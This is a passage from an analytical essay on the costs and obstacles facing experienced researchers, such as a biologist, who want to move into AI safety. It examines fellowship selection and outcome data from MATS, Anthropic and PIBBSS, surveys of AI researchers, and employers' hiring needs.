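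The fellowship covers much of the switching cost we counted for the biologist. MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel for its winter 2027 programme. That is less than METR or Anthropic would pay her, but she may lose little compared with a postdoc's salary.

In its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, MATS reported that the lowest stipend alumni would have accepted averaged $2,160 a month, and that 35 per cent would have taken part for nothing. It cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which allowed it to accept about 18 more people. But the survey could reach only people who had found the earlier stipend acceptable. As MATS acknowledged, the survey could not show what would have persuaded someone who never applied, such as a 40-year-old with a mortgage.

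### Who gets a place

MATS has become much harder to get into. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15 per cent. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent, according to MATS's unsigned analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* A language model first screened out about a tenth of applicants. Language models then scored the remaining 1,991 to narrow them to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of those. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list.

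For experimental research on models, MATS scored each applicant as follows:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × (technical execution) + 0.15 × (soft skills).

When MATS scores applicants, technical execution is 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the projects she applies for, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. Experience from a distant field therefore keeps 60 per cent of its value. This happens to be close to the figure for citations, where a researcher who makes a very large pivot keeps 64 per cent of her usual chance of a highly cited paper.

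The discount could easily decide whether the biologist gets in. Suppose she scores 9 out of 10 for research, 4 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills, while a recent machine-learning graduate scores 6, 7 and 7 (all invented marks). With no discount, her overall score would be 6.95 and his would be 6.5. Hers would fall to about 6.3, just below his, if MATS treated her experience as adjacent, and to about 5.2 if MATS treated it as distant. She would do best to apply for projects where her biology counts as relevant. These are becoming easier to find, since MATS added a biosecurity track for autumn 2026.

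It is hard to say whether 0.60 is the right number. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, from the same unsigned series, tested whether other values would predict better whom mentors ranked, and found almost no improvement. But this shows only that mentors discount distant experience about as much as the scoring does, and both could be wrong. The test also covered 480 people who had passed the scoring stage, so it left out the outsiders whom the discount had helped remove. To check the discount itself, MATS would need to compare the later research of fellows from near and distant fields who had similar scores before the discount.

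The results of the same test are more encouraging for mathematicians and physicists. Mathematical ability was a much better predictor of whom mentors ranked than its small weight in the formula would suggest. Machine-learning engineering added nothing to the prediction once the other scores were known. The scores probably overlap a good deal, since many good machine-learning engineers are also good software engineers, so this result doesn't mean mentors ignore the skill.

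Agreement with MATS about the risks also matters. MATS asked applicants to put a list of risks from AI in order, and scored how closely each answer matched its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants who scored in the top fifth, compared with 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference, and their years of involvement made only a little. A biologist who has read carefully for three months may therefore do about as well as someone who has attended safety events for three years. A biologist who thinks MATS is worried about the wrong risks will probably do badly, unless the score mainly reflects general ability.

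About 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved, learned how to write the application, or been close to getting in the first time. A rejection can therefore delay an entrant by several months without ending her attempt, though a postdoc whose contract is about to run out may not be able to wait.

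### How senior the entrants are

Established researchers made up only a small part of the earlier cohorts. Almost half of the winter 2023–24 scholars were students, and 28 per cent had a PhD or were working towards one, but only about 10 per cent had finished one. In an older post, MATS also put the share of postdocs at about 10 per cent and said it wanted more of them. It had been relying on the AI safety community to reach senior researchers, it said, but the community didn't seem to be doing so. Some senior researchers may therefore not have applied because they hadn't heard of the programme, and a larger stipend wouldn't have changed that.

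MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20 per cent in the sixth cohort to 28 per cent in the ninth, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44 to 35 per cent. The figures for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, add up to only 75 per cent, so it is unclear whether these trends continued.

These degrees don't show how many people have switched fields. A new machine learning PhD and a biologist with four years of postdoctoral work both count as having a doctorate, but the machine learning graduate may hardly have to switch. Separate figures by subject and by years since the last degree would be much better evidence about lock-in.

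We also don't know how long people typically take to get from first contact to full-time work. A survey of current safety staff would underestimate this time, because it would leave out everyone who was still trying or had given up. It would have missed the career changer who had spent about 740 hours on the search by the end of 2024. A better study would enrol people when they start an introductory course and follow all of them for several years.

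### What happened afterwards

According to MATS, 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and 10 per cent have co-founded a still-active start-up in the field. Its announcement for summer 2026 gives the same 80 per cent figure for all alumni. MATS gives no response rate for these figures, so it is unclear whether they cover everyone or only those who stayed in touch.

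A survey in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 replies from MATS alumni. MATS had supported about 450 people by then, so if it surveyed all of them, a little over a quarter replied. Someone who has returned to biology has less reason to reply than someone with a new job at a safety organisation, so the results could greatly overstate the programme's success. The overview of the selection data, MATS (2026), therefore treats them as an upper limit. The breakdown by employer also looks unreliable, because it lists 94 per cent of 18 people from one recent group as working for an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent as working for a leading AI company.

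The response rate is known for an older follow-up. In 2024, 36 people from the winter cohort continued into a four-month extension, and MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of them about five months after it ended. Eleven of the 18 (61 per cent) were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no work. The share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the other 18 was working full-time on AI safety, to 81 per cent, if all of them were.

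"Working on AI safety" also covers very different situations. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, which often depends on successive short grants, and 22 per cent were doing PhDs. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety.

Their mentors had expected more, judging during the winter programme that 23 of 56 scholars could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. The follow-up took place about nine months after the programme ended and covered only some of the same people, so the rest may still have succeeded. Even so, the comparison suggests that a mentor's assessment during a fellowship is a poor substitute for tracking what people do next.

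| Programme | Backgrounds | Applicants and places | Outcome | Replies | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 28% had or were doing a PhD | 429 applicants, 63 places | Over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle | 56 of 63 in the final survey | End of programme |
| MATS extension, 2024 | Drawn from the winter cohort | 50 applicants, 36 places | 61% full-time in AI safety, 17% without work | 18 of 36 | About 5 months |
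| MATS, all who finished before 2025 | Mixed | — | 80% in AI safety or security | Not given | Varies |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Mixed | 2,203 applicants, 126 offers | Too early | — | — |
| Anthropic fellows, past cohorts | Physics, mathematics, computing, cybersecurity | 10–15 places planned for the pilot | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | Not needed | — |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | Usually a PhD or above, from other fields | 12 fellows | Several named moves, no overall rate | — | Within months |

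### The obstacles that remained

For the winter retrospective, MATS also asked scholars what still stood between them and a career in AI safety. At the end of the programme, more than 60 per cent named their publication record, and in its retrospective on another cohort, MATS reported 75 per cent. Ten weeks is a short time to finish a paper. The biologist would arrive with papers, but safety employers may struggle to judge them, so she might have the same problem as a student who has published nothing.

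Funding came second, and more scholars saw it as an obstacle at the end than at the beginning. Most had to get outside funding to continue into the extension. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports such research, funded 30 of the 42 who applied. MATS now funds the extension itself and, according to its *Summer 2026*, accepts roughly 80 per cent of the fellows who apply. Fellows today therefore probably face the funding problem up to a year later, with more finished research to show.

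Of the 16 people who completed the 2024 extension's final survey, at least 60 per cent worried about technical readiness, including adverts from leading companies that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30 and 50 per cent mentioned visas or location. A 12-week fellowship can't remove these switching costs. MATS also said it had not helped people enough with backup plans, and that it was concerned that three people in so small a sample were out of work.

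### Programmes that look outside the field

Anthropic's fellowship requires unusually few credentials. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. *Apply Today* (2026), a careers notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, describes the current version as four months long, with the next group due to start in January 2027. Applicants need strong Python but no PhD, publications or previous machine-learning experience. The biologist would meet these requirements once she could program well.

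Anthropic said in an earlier advert that more than 80 per cent of its first cohort of fellows produced papers and more than 40 per cent joined the company full-time. If the cohort was as large as planned, 40 per cent is only four to six people. Anthropic also says that over 35 per cent of fellows from all past cohorts joined it to work full-time on safety. In a more recent advert, it says that between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer.

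These figures have one advantage over those from MATS, because Anthropic knows whom it hired and doesn't depend on former fellows answering a survey. But a fellowship that leads to jobs at the company that runs it is partly a long job interview, and Anthropic might have hired some of these people anyway. The figures also don't separate the physicists from the computer scientists. The programme now has tracks in machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning, and its advert mentions projects on AI capabilities, so future fellows who join Anthropic won't necessarily have entered AI safety.

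The fellowship that best fits the biologist is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). It pairs researchers from fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour with mentors in AI alignment. Most of the researchers have at least a PhD. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* describes the 12 fellows from 2024, most of whom spent three months in London. One, Matthew Clarke, came from biomedical research and studied which concepts tend to appear together in a language model's internal representations. Another, Agustín Martínez Suñé, worked on safety guarantees for AI agents and received a postdoc offer, which PIBBSS credits to the fellowship.

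A third fellow, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. He worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. He planned to keep collaborating with researchers who apply it to AI safety, and might also supervise doctoral students in the subject. Like the economists with Alignment Project grants, he could do this without giving up his post.

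PIBBSS chose these cases as highlights, and it says that Clarke and Liokumovich might not otherwise have changed careers. It does not say how many of the 12 stayed. In its retrospective, PIBBSS reports that fellows needed more technical support with experiments and more structured support after the programme. A scientist from another field would probably notice both gaps more than a machine-learning graduate, who can already run the experiments and knows more people to ask for a job.

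The programme is now called Principles of Intelligence, and others have copied its model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a fellowship in Cape Town that builds on that model but is for junior researchers.

Governance fellowships also take people from distant fields. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes a three-month research fellowship for people early in their careers and established professionals new to AI governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a Harvard doctoral student in applied physics who models the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes. His project was on safety frameworks for future AI companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yohan Mathew, a former technical lead at Oracle who had also co-founded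 a start-up. He had a background in AI safety and governance research before the fellowship.

These cases suggest that specialists can enter AI safety. But a list of fellows includes only those who got in, and we would need to know how many physicists and psychologists applied to tell whether they were less likely to be accepted than computer scientists.

### Would they have entered anyway?

Even if 80 per cent of MATS alumni work in AI safety, many of them might have entered the field without the programme. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have done without it. Thirteen per cent said they would have done alignment research with another mentor, and 24 per cent said they would have done it alone. So at least 37 per cent expected to do this research anyway, if only for that winter. Another 21 per cent said they would have worked at a technology company outside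 alignment, and some might have moved into AI safety later.

Suppose 80 of 100 MATS alumni now work in AI safety. If 37 of them would have done so without the programme, it added 43 people to the field, but if 65 would have, it added only 15. MATS could report the same success rate in both cases. The programme may also have made some of those who would have entered anyway better researchers, or brought them in sooner, which a count of people doesn't capture.

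Many MATS fellows would probably have entered AI safety anyway, because the program looks for people who are already committed. Selecting for commitment is sensible, since training someone who soon returns to finance does little for AI safety, but it would produce a high success rate even if the 12 weeks taught the fellows nothing.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said that MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. These answers don't settle the matter either, because people can't easily tell which of these benefits got them a job, and those who enjoyed the programme may give it too much credit. The benefits also differ in what they add to the field, since better skills let a person do work she couldn't do before, while a better résumé may just help her win a post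 that another capable applicant would have filled.

Comparing people just above and just below the admission line would give a better estimate of a fellowship's effect. If a mentor has room for three fellows, the third and fourth people on the list may be almost equally good, but only the third gets a place. If, across many such lists, the third-ranked people are much more likely than the fourth-ranked to be working in AI safety two years later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

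Researchers would do better to compare the 126 people who received MATS offers for summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list than to compare applicants just above and below the cut-off at the scoring stage. Applicants who only just passed that cut-off almost never got an offer, so they had nearly the same chance of becoming fellows as those who just missed it. Researchers would have to classify each person by the original decision, even if someone on the waiting list later got a place. Otherwise the people who waited most patiently, who may also be the keenest, would be counted among those who received offers.

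One cohort is probably too small for this comparison. If 80 per cent of those with offers and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list later worked in AI safety, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points even if everyone replied. To make the groups more alike, researchers could use only the 40 people closest to the cutoff for offers on each side, but the margin would grow to about 20 points. Pooling 40 people from each side in three cohorts would reduce it to about 11. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect the data fairly quickly.

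A lottery among applicants close to the cutoff would be more reliable still, because chance alone would decide which of them got in. MATS might lose little by running one. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained only between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, helped predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. The predictions were weak partly because mentors rated only the people they had accepted, most of whom were strong. But the results still suggest that mentors can't reliably tell whether the third person on a list is better than the fourth.

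Both designs measure the effect of MATS compared with whatever rejected applicants do instead. Some will join another fellowship, and some will reapply to MATS and get in. A small difference between the groups could therefore mean that MATS has little effect, or that rejected applicants have other good routes into AI safety. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the rejected applicants what they did, and persuade them to answer.

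Fellowship results would be much more useful to a biologist if programmes recorded each applicant's previous field. Suppose that 9 out of 10 machine-learning graduates stay in AI safety after a fellowship, but 8 would have entered without it. Of 10 biologists, 5 stay, but only 1 would have entered without it. The fellowship adds four biologists to the field and only one machine-learning graduate, even though the graduates have the higher success rate. A programme that chose fellows by their expected success rate would turn the biologists away.

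## Whether switching costs are what limits the supply of entrants

Making it cheaper to move would bring more biologists into AI safety only if the cost is what keeps them out. They may never have heard of the field, may find its arguments weak, or may apply and find no place. The number of people who enter in a year depends on all of these, and we can write it as a product:

entrants = A × k × p × w × f.

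A is the number of people with suitable ability, and k is the share of them who know of the field. Of those who know of it, p is the share who accept that it matters, and w is the share of that group who are willing to move that year. The share of the willing who find a place is f. Switching costs and opportunity costs both mainly affect w.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 people have the ability, half of them know of the field, and a fifth of those accept that it matters. That leaves 20,000 people. If one in twenty of them, or 1,000, is willing to move in a given year, and 30 per cent of those find a place, 300 people enter. This total is plausible, since McAleese's estimates imply that the field gained about 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025, after subtracting those who left. But many other combinations of shares would also give 300.

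Because the shares are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The smallest share, here the 5 per cent who are willing to move, is therefore not necessarily the bottleneck. That depends on how far each share could rise and how much it would take to raise it. In this example, awareness could only double, while willingness could in principle rise twentyfold.

### When more candidates mean more entrants

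The example assumes that 30 per cent of willing people find a place, however many such people there are. If employers have only 300 places, doubling the number of willing people to 2,000 halves their chances, and 300 still enter.

Lower switching costs could still change who gets those places. Suppose the 1,000 willing people are 900 beginners and 100 experienced professionals, and that employers fill 300 places with 50 of the professionals and 250 of the beginners. A grant programme then doubles the number of professionals willing to move. If employers still hire half of the professionals and the number of places stays fixed, 50 more professionals enter and 50 fewer beginners do. AI safety gains only the difference between what those professionals contribute and what the beginners they displaced would have contributed.

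But suppose employers also had 50 senior posts empty because nobody with enough experience had applied. The extra professionals could fill those posts without displacing anyone. If 20 of them each supervised two beginners whom nobody else had time to supervise, another 40 people could enter the field.

| | Experienced entrants | Beginners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 50 | 250 | 300 |
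| After the grants, with places fixed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| After the grants, with 50 empty senior posts to fill | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| The same, if 20 of the new arrivals each supervise two beginners | 100 | 290 | 390 |

*Illustrative numbers of entrants in a year.*

Scarce places also raise switching costs. If ten people each spend six months preparing for one post, they spend five years in total, and nine get nothing for it. Each has to decide whether to prepare before knowing who will get the post, so a small f also lowers w. A professor who decides retraining isn't worth it may look locked in even though she would happily retrain for a guaranteed post.

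### What AI researchers think, and what they would do about it

Surveys of people outside the field mostly cover AI researchers, so they can't show whether the structural biologist's colleagues have heard of AI safety. They can still help test whether switching costs limit entry, because AI researchers already have many of the technical skills and should have low switching costs. If most of them stay away, the need to retrain is unlikely to be the main reason.

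The best evidence on whether AI researchers are willing to work on alignment is old. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes 40- to 60-minute interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only about 40 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who gave an answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so the true share was probably lower than 13 in 55. If the other 42 would all have said no, it was 13 in 97.

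Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would want a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the uninterested said they had other priorities, skills and positions. Others wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, and some felt unqualified, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Giving up a current position is an opportunity cost, and feeling unqualified may reflect a switching cost. But those who wanted examples weren't yet persuaded, and a grant would have done little to change their minds.

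Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. We would expect this gap if acting on a belief takes effort or sacrifice. But some researchers may have said their beliefs had changed just to be polite, and the interviews and follow-up took place before the release of ChatGPT, which changed many researchers' views of how fast AI was advancing.

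Newer surveys measure concern instead of willingness, and their results depend heavily on the question asked. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* More than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 per cent also agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

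A third of Field's respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas, and Field suggests that people who want to communicate about the subject should explain the concepts first. This may help, but lack of concern could be causing the unfamiliarity, since somebody who thinks the risk is remote has little reason to read about it. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and about 9 per cent of respondents were already safety researchers.

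O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) seem to find much less concern in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They analysed replies collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published on AI. Asked what one thing worried them most, 3.4 per cent named existential risk and 4.0 per cent named alignment and control. More named malicious use, misinformation or job losses, and 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

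Both surveys can be right, because a researcher can agree that her profession should be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation. She can also agree without giving anything up. Neither survey included a question about whether respondents would change their own work, so neither measures w.

Even 3.4 per cent is a lot of people. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from a list of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. If the same share of the whole list worried most about existential risk, that would be about 5,600 people, or five times McAleese's count of everybody working on AI safety. Some of them already work on it, and the 7.6 per cent who answered the survey may not be typical of the list. But even if the true share were half as large, they would still outnumber the field. A shortage of worried AI researchers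 is therefore unlikely to be what limits the field's size, though many of the 5,600 may not be good enough at the work, or willing to do it.

The nonprofit Arkose tried to turn that kind of concern into involvement. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals, 179 of whom it had found by emailing people with papers at leading conferences. Only 52 per cent gave feedback, which they did immediately after the call. Arkose reported that 78 per cent of those respondents, or about 41 per cent of everyone it called, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

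If many of those professionals later changed jobs, that would suggest they had mainly lacked information or encouragement. Arkose published no count of career changes with these figures, and it has since closed for lack of funding. Its records could still help anyone following up the 311.

People may also know about the field but not how to enter it. The nonprofit AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in AI safety in early 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked there recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents wanted help that already existed. A better list of courses and grants could have lowered their switching costs at very little expense.

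### Which people employers cannot find

Employers describe a shortage of supervisors more often than a shortage of applicants. In its 2025 interviews with employers and funders, MATS found that technical organisations had too few senior people to train junior ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring suffers, so organisations can't create places with money alone. They therefore try to hire people who need very little supervision.

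Recent job adverts fit this account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, excluding the leading AI companies. Forty-six per cent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 per cent, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. However, a one-day count at eight organisations is a small sample, and an advert for a senior post doesn't show that the employer will struggle to fill it.

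In 2025, the leaders of 38 organisations gave 80,000 Hours a different list of the people they had most trouble finding: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Cheaper retraining would help with some of these shortages, but it can't change someone's citizenship. Barnes also concludes that people often don't need ten years' experience to contribute.

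This is easier to reconcile with the interviews if employers want independence, which doesn't always come with age. A researcher may be able to run a project alone three years after a doctorate, or may never have done so after twenty years in a large laboratory.

BlueDot thinks the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. If 30 hours were enough, the switching cost would be trivial. That much time may be enough for an engineer whose skills already fit, but the career changer had spent about 740 hours and was still looking.

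Part of the shortage comes from what people want to do. 80,000 Hours, reporting on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, says the field lacks research managers, executives and founders, and that people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves. A researcher who avoids management because they would hate it isn't being kept out by switching costs. Some managers in other industries might like the work, but they would need at least some familiarity with AI safety research.

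The way employers assess candidates can make it harder to switch fields. The hiring managers told MATS that their best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". An excellent reference from the biologist's supervisor might therefore hardly improve her chances.

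A few employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as a longer fellowship. A trial would let the biologist show what she can do even if she doesn't know the right people. But she would need four weeks away from her laboratory, which is harder for somebody running experiments than for a student on summer break.

Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. The number of places in those organisations is fixed, at least for a while, so retraining grants would only change who filled them.

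### Many beginners and few veterans

If switching costs rise with time in a field, people will mostly enter AI safety before they have settled in another field. AI safety will then have many juniors and few experienced people, which is what employers describe. But there are several other reasons to expect the same pattern.

Recent growth explains much of it. If McAleese's figures are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025, or 64 per cent, had joined since 2022. Few people could have had five years' experience of AI safety by 2025, even without switching costs. However, growth doesn't explain why the newcomers are mostly young, since a field can also grow by hiring 45-year-olds.

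The way the field recruits is a better explanation than switching costs for why few established researchers enter AI safety. University groups introduce students to the field, and short fellowships suit people who can easily move to another city for a summer. Neither is a good way to reach a biology professor, who may not know the fellowships exist.

Newer researchers may also be easier to persuade. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which those with no more than five years' experience were more sympathetic to alignment research. The simpler explanation is that they formed their views more recently, when the subject was better known. Switching costs could also explain it, if people with more to lose are slower to accept an argument for moving.

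The selection process can screen out experienced outsiders who do apply. MATS marks down research experience from distant fields, and employers rely on references that outsiders don't have. Organisations also look for different skills as they grow. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* found in 2024 that organisations with fewer than 10 staff mainly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also wanted managers and communicators. If many small organisations grow at about the same time, they will all start looking for managers together.

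| Explanation | Where experienced people drop out | What should bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | After accepting that the work matters, usually before applying | Paid retraining, or leave with a right to return |
| Opportunity costs | At the same point | Higher pay and senior posts |
| Recruitment aimed at students | Before hearing of the field or its programmes | Direct contact with senior researchers |
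| Disagreement about the risk | After hearing the arguments | Better evidence about the risk |
| Selection criteria | After applying | Work trials, or more credit for outside experience |
| Recent growth | They don't drop out, but few have had time to gain experience in AI safety | Time |

We can therefore infer very little about lock-in from the ages of people in the field. We would need to know at which step the missing people dropped out, but the surveys so far haven't followed anyone from one step to the next.

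### Does the queue show that lock-in matters little?

People who doubt that switching costs limit the field can point to the number of people who already want to enter it. MATS turns away about 94 per cent of applicants. AISI received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project and funded 60. Most of these applicants had apparently decided that they could bear the switching costs. Other research indirectly supports this view, finding that English graduates specialise early but still change fields more often than Scottish graduates. If enough people already want to enter the field, making it easier to switch will lead to more applications and more rejections.

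The obvious reply is that AI safety is turning away junior applicants while it lacks experienced people. A recent graduate who fails to get a fellowship can't take the post of the person who would have supervised her. On this view, lowering switching costs for a few dozen experienced people could do more than lowering them for thousands of students, because each experienced person could open places for several others.

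This reply works only if people from outside the field can supervise. A biologist who has run a laboratory for twenty years could probably manage safety researchers fairly soon, but she would need much longer to become their scientific mentor. The field can also produce its own mentors, since those who joined in 2022 will have five years' experience in 2027. This helps less if the important decisions come before then.

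The reply also shows only that switching costs could matter. Experienced people might be missing from AI safety because nobody has approached them, because they find the arguments weak, or because of opportunity costs, which a retraining grant wouldn't reduce. The evidence suggests fairly clearly that a shortage of places limits beginners, but it doesn't yet favour switching costs over the other explanations for why experienced people are missing.

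### How to find out

Researchers could survey a random sample of experienced scientists in one subject, such as biology, and ask each person whether she had heard of AI safety, thought it mattered, and had considered working on it, and what had stopped her. They could then ask whether she would move if offered a paid year of training and a right to return, and whether a higher salary would make a difference. People tend to overstate what they would do in hypothetical cases, but the answers would at least show at which step most of them drop out.

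An experiment would be more convincing. A funder could find 600 experienced people who think AI safety is important and whom employers say they would like to hire, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get nothing, the second an hour's call with an adviser, and the third the same call plus an offer of a paid year and help in arranging a right to return. If the call alone led as many people to switch as the full offer did, the obstacle was a lack of information, whereas if only the full offer led people to switch, the obstacle was switching costs. With 200 people in each group, switching rates of 4 and 10 per cent would be just far enough apart to distinguish from chance.

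The experiment wouldn't show whether the movers added to the total or displaced someone else. To find out, researchers could compare organisations whose first choice for a senior post accepted with those whose first choice withdrew late for personal reasons. If the first group hired more beginners over the next two years, experienced entrants probably create places. There may be few such cases, but employers already have most of the records.

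### What other fields would lose

Many experienced researchers would do more good where they are than in AI safety, though so far we have counted everyone who stays out as a loss. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers and AI researchers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their respondents also clearly favoured government funding of AI in healthcare and education. A researcher who shares these priorities and stays in medical AI is not kept there by switching costs.

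Even someone who thinks AI safety is more important should count the loss to the field a researcher leaves, which is greatest for the people most wanted in AI safety. In the earlier example, biology lost only 0.1 units of good a year because the biologist's replacement was nearly as good as she was. Suppose an exceptional scientist produces 3.0 units a year and the best available replacement produces 1.0. Biology then loses 2.0 a year when she leaves. If she would produce 3.5 in AI safety, in a post that another candidate would have filled with 1.2, AI safety gains 2.3 and the net gain is only 0.3 a year. The output lost during the years she spends learning could easily cancel that gain.

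Some scientists are also more useful to AI safety if they stay in their own field. An organisation that tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs advice from people who know current laboratory methods. A biologist who runs a laboratory can say which steps fail in practice, but five years after leaving it her knowledge may be out of date. She could keep her knowledge current by staying in the laboratory and advising the organisation one day a month, much as the economists with Alignment Project grants spend part of their time on alignment.
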